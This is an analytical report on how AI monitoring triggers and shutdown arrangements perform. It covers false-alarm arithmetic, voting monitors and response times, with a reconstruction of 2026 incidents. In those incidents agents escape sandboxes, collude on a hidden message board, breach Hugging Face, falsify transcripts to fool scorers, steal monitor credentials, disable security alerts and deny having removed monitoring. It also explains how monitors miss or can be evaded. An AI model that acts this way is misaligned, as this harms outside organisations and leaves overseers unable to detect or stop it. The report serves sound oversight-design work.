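The strength of this reply depends on what evidence the other layers use. Activation classifiers and network logs do not depend on the model writing down its purpose, so they may still catch what its reasoning leaves out. But the automated investigators in OpenAI's monitoring system use any available reasoning along with the agent's actions, so they lose part of their evidence too. A developer could measure the loss by removing the reasoning from a set of staged attacks, running every layer on what remains, and counting the attacks that all of them miss.

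## False alarms, human confirmation and the time left to act

A monitor can also fail by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the false alarm triggers a protective action, engineers call it a spurious trip. The opposite error is a missed demand, in which the danger is real but the protection comes too late or not at all. A monitor typically scores each run for how suspicious it looks, and its operators set the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more dangerous runs but also stops more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once takes a better monitor or more information.

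### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs a day, one of which is dangerous. Its monitor detects 90% of dangerous runs and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it produces about 100 false alerts a day and 0.9 real ones, so an alert has less than a 1% chance of being real.

False alerts far outnumber real ones because dangerous runs are so rare (they have a low base rate). Raising the detection rate to 99% would barely change the ratio, leaving about 100 false alerts for each real one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would bring it down to about 11 for each real one.

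If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking 100 a day takes 25 hours of work. Someone who checks 20 a day would meet a real one about every five or six working days, and could be right 99% of the time by dismissing them all unread. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an important signal may be buried in routine data, or that repeated harmless alarms may gradually change what a person thinks deserves a reaction. They did not observe real responders, but both problems are plausible. Staff can also investigate a real alert and misjudge it, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

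Carlucci and colleagues also expect developers to remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. A rule written for a danger that arises once in five years will catch nothing in most years, even if it works perfectly. Before deleting such a rule, developers should stage the danger and see whether the rule catches it.

The other temptation is to raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false alerts from 100 a day to 10 but lowers detection from 90% to 70%. Missed dangerous runs would rise from about 37 a year to about 110. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each error costs. If p is the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that a stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping a harmless run, then acting on the alert pays when

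p × L > (1 − p) × C

In the example, stopping on every alert is worthwhile if L, the average loss from a real danger, is more than about 110 times C, the cost of a pause. If a pause wastes $500 of computing, that loss must be more than about $55,000. So it can be worth stopping on every alert even when nearly all of them are false, provided that pauses are cheap.

OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards, including the session monitor it built after the speedrun, as deliberately conservative. It says it has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. Starting strict and tuning later seems the right order, but the tuning needs care. Users complain about false alarms but not about misses that go unnoticed, so everyday feedback pushes the threshold only toward fewer alarms.

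A monitor can produce few enough alerts for people to review. AINews reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent about 1,000 to people as moderately severe. That is six or seven a day, and many came from OpenAI's own tests. But a monitor that missed most dangerous runs would also produce few alerts, so the low number is reassuring only with evidence of a high detection rate.

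### Voting

Engineers can also combine several monitors and stop the system only when a certain number of them flag a run as dangerous. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the monitors are independent and that each misses 10% of dangerous runs and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones.

| The run stops if | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs stopped | False stops a day in 100,000 runs |
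|---|---|---|---|
| a single monitor flags it | 10% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| either of two flags it (one-out-of-two) | 1% | about 2% | about 2,000 |
| both of two flag it (two-out-of-two) | 19% | 0.01% | about 10 |
| any two of three flag it (two-out-of-three) | 2.8% | 0.03% | about 30 |

One-out-of-two misses a dangerous run only if both monitors miss it, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1. It stops a harmless run if either one errs, which has a chance of 1 − 0.99². Two-out-of-three misses a dangerous run if at least two monitors miss it:

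3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The same calculation with 0.01 in place of 0.1, and 0.99 in place of 0.9, gives its spurious rate of 0.03%.

Two-out-of-three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single monitor, which is why it is common in nuclear and chemical plants, where a needless shutdown is expensive. Compared with one-out-of-two, it misses nearly three times as many dangerous runs but makes about 1/67 as many false stops. If a stop causes little disruption, one-out-of-two is the better choice, and it needs one fewer monitor.

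Voting reduces both false alarms and misses less when the monitors tend to err on the same runs. For example, every monitor may flag legitimate security research as an attack. If all three flag the same 0.5% of harmless runs, a two-out-of-three vote will stop at least that 0.5%, about 17 times the figure in the table.

Developers may be using two-out-of-two without calling it that. When a second stage can discard the first stage's alarms, a person sees a run only if both stages flag it. Suppose the second stage in the earlier example passes on 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones. False alerts fall from 100 a day to five, a manageable number to review, but overall detection falls from 90% to 81%.

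Operators also have to decide what happens when one of three monitors is out of service. If they count the missing monitor as a vote to stop, the other two become a one-out-of-two system, which produces more false stops. If they count it as a vote to continue, the other two become a two-out-of-two system, and the miss rate rises from 2.8% to 19%. Voting also affects timing, because a two-out-of-three system cannot act until a second monitor has raised a flag.

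### An automatic action that caused the accident

Automatic protection failed to operate at Buncefield and Salem. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function activated when it should not have, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The function, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to bring it back up, until the aircraft dived into the sea. Less than five months later, a faulty reading set off the same function on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed.

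MCAS responded as designed to the reading it received. Comparing that reading with the other sensor's would have revealed the problem. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the sensors disagree by too much.

When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong, so designers have to decide in advance which error is worse. An airliner can fly safely without MCAS, so a disagreement should switch MCAS off. A petrol tank can wait for its next delivery, so a disagreement between its level sensors should close the valves. Pausing on a disagreement is usually reasonable for an agent that writes code, but much less obviously so for one that runs equipment people depend on.

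Boeing's safety argument also relied on the pilots as a backup, assuming that they would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

A kill switch is less dangerous than MCAS in one respect, because withholding a model's output is milder than moving an aircraft's control surface. But the comparison still applies when stopping the model has consequences of its own.

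### When stopping an AI system is costly or dangerous

Carlucci and colleagues consider it unsafe to kill an agent that is working normally. The stop might cut off an operation halfway and leave a shared resource reserved for the stopped agent, so that other programs get stuck. A false stop can also damage trust, making people slower to order or obey the next one. They also warn that as companies hand over more work to the AI, other systems may come to depend on it so heavily that nobody can shut it down safely.

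Even a stop that does no damage can cost money and delay work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one by one before letting them resume. By 18 August, a significant number of the workloads using its Astra model were still waiting for more secure environments. The company was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the stop had delayed that research too. OpenAI speaks of "great cost and delays" but gives no total.

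OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a further pause in September ended on 1 October, when training resumed with the models cut off from the internet. Both pauses were deliberate responses to real incidents, not false alarms, but they show how much a broad stop can delay.

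An outage of Control Room is a spurious trip, since it stops every connected job. If the service were available 99.9% of the time, outages would halt research for about nine hours a year. That is reasonable for a switch that fails safe, but the design would be a poor one for an AI system that a hospital needs at all times.

### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous event and the harm, if nothing intervenes. A triggered safeguard is useful only if its whole response fits inside it:

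detection time + decision time + shutdown time < process safety time

A common industry rule of thumb is to use no more than half of the available time, which leaves a margin for delays. At Buncefield, about two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the first spill. Closing the valves would have taken a small part of that, so a working sensor would have left plenty of time.

Carlucci and colleagues similarly require that, for any AI action relevant to safety, detection and intervention take less time than the system's "operational velocity" allows. The wording is loose, since a delay and a speed are not directly comparable. The sensible reading is that the response must be complete before the action causes harm.

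OpenAI's published time limits allow a rough comparison. Suppose the monitor checks a run every 30 minutes, as the company plans for some of its traffic, and a dangerous event starts just after a check. Up to 30 minutes may pass before the next check, another 30 before the alert and another 30 before staff decide. Control Room then takes up to 35 seconds, so the whole response could take about 91 minutes.

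| Event | Time before the harm | Would a 91-minute response be fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes data or sends out a confidential file | seconds | no |
| The speedrun upload | about an hour | no |
| The Hugging Face intrusion, counted from when the agents left their sandbox | more than 30 hours | yes |
| Harmful code that waits several days for human review | days | yes |

The limits permit 91 minutes, but real responses can be much quicker. The figure for Hugging Face comes from a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time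 to prevent the breach but not every harm, because the agents were using another organisation's account before they got into Hugging Face.

Responses can also be far slower than the limits. On 19 July 2026, before the new rules, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about agents in the company's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. A 35-second kill switch would have barely shortened that delay, during which the agents gained much wider access.

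When oversight is too slow, Carlucci and colleagues require the system to detect the gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. Slowing every action greatly reduces how much the agent can do. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions during a 30-minute delay, and limiting it to ten unreviewed actions would mean one action every three minutes. Holding back only the actions with outside consequences, such as uploads and deletions, disrupts the work much less, because the agent can continue with everything else.

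In the paper's analysis of code review, the monitor examines a session after it ends, so its warning may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. The company could avoid this by merging a change only after the monitor has checked the session that produced it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August 2026 rule sets a 30-minute limit for issuing an alert after the monitoring system surfaces a concern. Staff also have 30 minutes to clear the most serious alarms. If they can't "conclusively determine" in that time that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

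Normally, someone who wants to stop an expensive run has to show that it is dangerous, but under this rule someone who wants to continue it has to show that it is harmless. This changes what happens when staff cannot tell whether an alert is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can tell within 30 minutes for half of all real alerts and 80% of false ones. If unclear runs continue, half of the real dangers continue with them. Pausing unclear runs stops all the real dangers but also pauses the runs behind 20% of the false alarms.

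The rule should also help with an incentive problem. Carlucci and colleagues describe people who know they should stop a system but hesitate because doing so has drawbacks for them or their organisation. An engineer who stops a colleague's training run because of a suspicion may have to defend that decision. Under the rule, the engineer only has to point out that nobody has cleared the alarm.

A good deal still depends on people and on the monitor:

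- The first 30 minutes start when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so the rule puts no limit on how long a danger can go unnoticed.
- The duty to pause applies only to the most serious alerts, so the monitor has to judge the severity correctly as well as detect the event.
- The activity continues while staff investigate.
- Staff decide what counts as conclusive, and a tired investigator may be tempted to lower the bar as the deadline approaches. Someone else could re-examine a sample of the alarms that staff cleared, especially those they cleared in the last few minutes.

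It also has to be clear who decides. OpenAI pages three teams at once, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that each controller may assume another is dealing with the problem. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published eight days after the rule, OpenAI still lists clarifying who may pause or terminate activity as unfinished work. Naming one person on each shift who must decide would be a simple improvement.

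If the alerts that trigger the rule are rare, most responders will know the procedure only from drills. According to AINews, the earlier coding monitor had raised no alerts at its highest severity level in about five months, though that level was for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming and was not the same category as in the August rule.

### Reviewing, blocking and stopping by default

Review after the fact does not delay the agent and covers the whole session, but it works only for damage that people can undo, such as a bad change to a code file with a saved earlier version.

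With blocking before execution, the agent proposes an action and waits for a verdict. The process safety time doesn't start while a harmful action is on hold, so a slow verdict delays the work but doesn't let the harm through. OpenAI's Codex has an optional mode of this kind, in which another model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own product on events it already understood.

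Checking every action makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, a run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false block. If only 20 of those actions need elevated permissions and the reviewer checks only those, the chance falls to 2%. But someone then has to decide correctly which actions need permission. A reviewer that considers each call alone can also miss a harmful sequence, so the whole session still needs review. Carlucci and colleagues expect that a blocked agent may look for another route, so several blocks in one run are a good reason to alert a person.

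OpenAI's rule relies on staff to order the pause, so the run continues if nobody answers a page, for example at night. The company says it is building a way to terminate evaluations if paged staff do not respond within a short period. Suppose that staff fail to answer 5% of pages, and that two false alarms a week are serious enough to page them. This would then end about five harmless evaluations a year, which seems worthwhile because the automatic stop would also end the run whenever a real alert went unanswered.

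The timer should keep running until a person either clears the alarm or orders a stop. A timer that stopped as soon as someone acknowledged the alert would not have helped in the September 2026 incident, when the run continued for hours despite a prompt response, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

### Should a person confirm the shutdown?

The best argument for having a person confirm an alarm is that most alarms about rare dangers are false. A person may also have information that the monitor lacks, for example that a strange-looking run is an approved security test. If stopping the system could corrupt data or interrupt a service that people need, someone should weigh that first. The 737 MAX crashes show the danger of letting one unverified sensor trigger a consequential action.

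But human confirmation takes time, and the agent may act before anyone can respond. People sleep, hesitate to interrupt valuable work, and get worse at spotting real alarms after many false ones. A program has none of these weaknesses, but it responds to false alarms just as it does to real ones. The 737 MAX is also evidence against human confirmation, because its designers relied on pilots to correct an automated system faster than they were able to.

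Much of the disagreement disappears if the program only pauses the run and a person decides what to do next, as with OpenAI's session monitor. The usual objection is that pausing a large training run leaves expensive chips idle. If a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, a 30-minute pause would waste $15,000, and two false alarms a week would waste about $1.6 million a year. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could tolerate that, but with two false alarms an hour, the run would never make progress. So whether a developer can afford automatic pauses depends largely on the monitor's false-alarm rate, which developers publish less often than its detection rate.

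Requiring a person to confirm a pause makes most sense when the harm would take many hours and the pause itself could do damage. If the harm would take seconds and a pause is safe, a program should pause the agent without waiting for a person or, better still, hold the agent's actions until a reviewer approves them. The worst case is an agent that can do serious harm in seconds and that nobody can safely interrupt, such as one controlling machinery. No arrangement of alarms and confirmations handles that case well, so the developer should not use the agent for such work until a simpler controller is ready to take over at any moment.

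## How triggers performed in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Staff had first seen agents getting round their restrictions about six weeks earlier, and monitoring tools had raised two alerts since then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report released the same day give dates, and often clock times, for these warnings and people's responses to them. This is probably the most detailed public record of a trigger chain in use, although nearly all of it comes from OpenAI, which was slow to stop its own agents.

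The table lists the signals in order and the part of the chain that failed each time. A scope failure means nobody had applied the monitor to the workload, while a coverage failure means the monitor was running but missed the danger.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and disallowed internet access | Leaders of the July response remain unaware of the board | Decision |
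| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network | On-call staff investigate and let the run continue | Decision |
| 5 July | An alert follows the crash of a shared service | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it; evaluations resume on 7 July | Decision |
| 8–18 July | OpenAI reports no alert | None, while agents break into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | Scope and coverage |
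| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The security tool detects unusual use of credentials | Staff begin stopping runs at 17:37 | Delay |
| 23 July | Staff report that every workload using the model family is shut down | They find one more version running on 29 July | Shutdown |

### An evaluation without chain-of-thought monitors

The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that stop customers from using the models for dangerous hacking, and relied on the sandbox to contain them.

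The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to find the board and join in.

OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on most of its internal coding work but had not extended them to these evaluations, so a hacking test had less monitoring than ordinary programming. A developer might hesitate to monitor such a test because a monitor that flags hacking would flag every run. The monitor would have to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else. That seems manageable in this case, because Hugging Face's servers were plainly not the assigned target.

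Even light monitoring would probably have caught the agents using a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. If OpenAI had read a random 5% of runs, the chance of missing all of the first 50 participants would have been 0.95^50, or about 8%. This assumes the reader works quickly and recognises the activity on sight. The agents' reasoning, in which one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", made the activity fairly easy to recognise.

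### Three warnings before the break-in

In May, during training, some of the agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared service that supplied software packages to their test environments. By 26 May they had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around then, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that this message board existed, or why it mattered. OpenAI now says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report released on the same day says they "could have".

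On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a cybersecurity tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. Detection had worked and the diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but intrusive behaviour may have seemed normal in a test of intrusion.

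The agents kept control of the service until heavy use crashed it late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they knew of and built a replacement. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

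Staff had repaired the equipment and put the same kind of workload back on it. Similarly, Salem's owner restarted the plant's reactor in 1983 after explaining the manual shutdown but without noticing that the automatic one had failed. OpenAI's responders had worked out how the agents took over the service, but they didn't know, as others in the company did, that supposedly separate agents were working together. The alert also depended partly on luck, because a group of agents that used the service less might never have crashed it.

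### Eleven days with no alert

OpenAI's published accounts contain no record of an alert about the agents between 8 July and the morning of 19 July. On 11 July agents extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server and, about twelve hours later, ran their own commands on one. By the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines, and on 13 July they copied private source code.

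The missing chain-of-thought monitors only partly explain the lack of reported alarms. The cybersecurity tool that had detected the scanning in June was still in use, and it raised no alarm that OpenAI has reported, so the monitoring in place failed too. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet before it found another route. That block could have served as a trigger, but the technical report mentions no alarm from it.

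Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's trigger chain therefore played no part in stopping the break-in, and no one knows how long it would have continued without Hugging Face's own defences. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

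### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned unusual activity by accounts associated with the package service. It did not identify an evaluation, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym only later. Staff first had to find out what to stop, which probably accounts for much of the delay, although OpenAI does not break the time down.

Meanwhile, the agents were moving through OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to list and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a cloud storage service. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their container, and by 16:48 one had created a new administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved an assigned task, and three minutes later responders began stopping the runs. Stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented all of these steps.

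The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, which had raised the alert. The technical report mentions no attempt to use them. But depending on what the credentials permitted, an agent holding them might have been able to read the monitor's data or interfere with it. From 14:43 until someone replaced the credentials, staff could not safely assume that no alerts meant nothing was happening. A delay in responding to an alert can therefore make the monitor a less reliable trigger.

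The shutdown took much longer to finish than to start. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and during the day they blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models were shut down. But on 29 July they found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) still handling a small amount of traffic.

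That checkpoint had stayed in service for six days after the report of a complete shutdown. OpenAI does not report that it did any harm. But operators can only use a kill switch on what they know is running, and the alert on 19 July covered only one part of the system. Control Room's job identifiers address this weakness. Staff could also confirm a shutdown by counting the requests that the inference engines are still serving for each model, instead of relying on reports from the teams that own the workloads.

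### OpenAI's claim about its new monitor

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible as far as detection goes, because the agents wrote down what they were doing, sometimes with their doubts about it. A competent monitor should catch a sentence like "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope," which one agent wrote in its reasoning.

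OpenAI received the June alert two weeks before the breach and the July alert six days before. A page one day ahead would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to those alerts.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule of August would probably have helped, but it doesn't quite address what went wrong in June. The on-call staff confirmed that the flagged activity was real and judged that it could continue. A responder could make the same mistake under the new rule by deciding that the monitor had flagged behaviour that was normal for a hacking test. OpenAI's plan to define in advance which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, addresses this mistake more directly.

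The detection result also calls for caution. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour involved. It is unclear whether the replay used a monitor tuned in this way. If it did, the result is good evidence that the monitor can recognise this intrusion, but weak evidence that it can recognise a different one.

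OpenAI has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate. METR puts the number of agents in these experiments in the tens of thousands, and all of them had been assigned to hack something. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% would have produced 200 false alarms alongside the real ones. The number of false alarms would strongly affect whether staff acted on the right alarm within a day.

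It is unclear whether the monitor would have caught the agents' first internet access after the rebuild or missed it and flagged something later. OpenAI's timeline puts that access at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server, but OpenAI says only that the page would have come more than a day before the breach. A published list of what the monitor flagged, and when, would settle this.

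### METR's investigation and its limits

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

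The numbers matter for monitoring because misbehaviour spread from agent to agent. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. When safety engineers estimate how often a plant will need its protection, they usually assume that one demand on the protection does not cause the next. Here, one missed run could lead to hundreds more dangerous ones. However, the large number of participants also gave a monitor many chances to notice something.

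A single agent's transcript could also be misleading. One agent became a coordinator and, during its active periods, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Any one of those nine transcripts might show only an agent helping with a small technical job. Someone who also read the coordinator's messages would see the purpose of the job much more clearly.

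METR also checked whether the records were accurate and found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified what a command did or returned, usually as a small test. The agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts and reject flags captured by cheating. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for these falsifications, but manual checks found several that the model had missed, including one by the agent that founded the main board. A live monitor would have had less time and less idea of what to expect than METR's investigators, who were searching recorded transcripts and knew what they were looking for.

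In its technical report, OpenAI says, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR, however, says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Both could be right if they are describing different runs or logs, but anyone relying on those logs for a trigger would want to know whether that explains the discrepancy. METR did at least find that the agents showed little tendency to disguise their chain of thought, and that the steps needed to set up a falsification remained visible in the transcript.

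METR's investigation did not cover the trigger chain, meaning who received each warning and why the runs continued. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the team's observation in May and the slow response on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR took no payment but used around $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls in drafting. None of this gives a reason to doubt the findings about the agents, but nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent check of the trigger chain.

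Other critics have focused on the containment. Transformer, a publication about AI, called the episode a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, and found it worrying that the models so easily breached an environment OpenAI had described as highly isolated. It granted that the guardrails might have stopped the attack had they been enabled, but noted that AI companies run models without guardrails internally, and that testers had found ways around GPT-5.6's guardrails anyway. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that industry critics more bluntly blame many such events on the companies' own security lapses. The record up to 7 July gives these critics considerable support, because people had the information they needed to stop the runs but restarted them.

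### The UK AI Security Institute's one-hour response

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced a similar problem and contained it faster. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the institute's test, which began on 25 July. The institute told agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but did not specify how they could use it. Some agents then acted against real accounts and services outside the simulation.

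On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. They later identified 19 events, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another company.

UK AISI responded in about a fifth of the time that OpenAI had needed nine days earlier. The institute was running the evaluation itself, so staff probably had fewer workloads to search and less doubt about who could stop them. Detection looks less impressive, because the evaluation had been running for up to three days. It is not known when the agents first crossed the boundary, or therefore how much of that time they spent outside it. The institute told OpenAI about the activity on 3 August, six days after finding it.

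A monitor of data transfers can also miss attacks that involve little data, such as a few persuasive messages. Associated Press reports that in a UK AISI test that summer, apparently the same one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person to approve malicious code. Anthropic reviewed the case and found the model very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Instructing an agent to stop may therefore fail.

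OpenAI describes another case from the same month, at the testing company Irregular. Staff had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. A simple check on outgoing connections could have caught this immediately, but a monitor looking for bad intentions would have found little, since the model appeared to be doing what its testers had asked.

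### A fast alert and a slow stop in September

By 20 September OpenAI had its new monitoring and its 30-minute rule in place. That day an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. When its permitted search tool did not find enough, it found a gap in the sandbox's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. It first asked about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its research task. It still failed to identify the author.

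According to *Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the agent received its first outside reply at 09:50, OpenAI's monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, a reviewer acknowledged the alert at 10:05, and the run ended at 12:34.

An automated monitor had therefore detected the problem in 12 minutes, without an outsider's complaint or a service crash. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:32 unless they had shown that the alarm was false, but the run continued for another two hours. Stan reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and that staff ended it by hand.

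A planned automatic stop may have made the human response worse. Someone who believes that a program has ended a run, or is about to, has little reason to end it themselves. Both safeguards then fail, although each looks sound on its own. If the system had been set up to tell whoever acknowledged the alert when the run ended, the missing confirmation would have exposed the failure within minutes.

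The three responses compare as follows:

| Case | First outside activity to alert | Alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | about 11.5 days | 5 hours 34 minutes, until staff began stopping runs |
| UK AISI, July | 3 days at most | about 1 hour, until containment |
| OpenAI, September | 12 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |

The July figure for OpenAI is measured from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and would be much longer if measured from May. OpenAI's detection was much faster in September than in July. Only 12 of the 164 minutes in the September case came before the alert, so a faster monitor would have saved very little time. These are single cases, though, and the September one is a favourable example of detection. DonanımHaber reports that a later review by OpenAI found similar attempts to get past the network restrictions, some of which its systems had failed to detect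 properly.

OpenAI responded by pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. When it restarted frontier training on 1 October without internet access, it kept some connections to other services for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then had other AI agents attack its training environments to look for weaknesses. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of these services.

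This complicates monitoring, because monitors need some of those connections. Logs have to leave the sandbox before anyone outside can read them, and the agent may be able to get out by the same route. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the attacking agents also found a hidden way to communicate with one another, and that OpenAI has added checks to its monitoring to detect such collaboration. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research have since found several more vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

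### Incidents that outsiders found

People outside OpenAI brought some of its agents' activity to public attention. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an early September report by researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

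On 28 September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May, four months earlier, and on 9 June. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said they resembled activity it had recently traced to the company's agents.

OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity, and Singh reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions tied to its agents. If only such a review uncovered an incident, no live trigger had worked, because no monitor was running, the monitor missed the activity, or nobody acted on the alert. The number of organisations informed doesn't give a miss rate, because OpenAI does not publish how many attempts its monitors stopped in time. Successful stops tend to leave no incident to report, so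 the public record probably makes the triggers look worse than they are.

Sometimes a safeguard at the receiving end is enough. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, according to the Associated Press.

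### Agents that disabled their monitoring

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary programming work. On 3 October an employee asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from staff feedback, and told it not to send any messages about the task. The agent treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. On 6 October an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed the monitoring system while moving a program, and then told its user that it had not done so.

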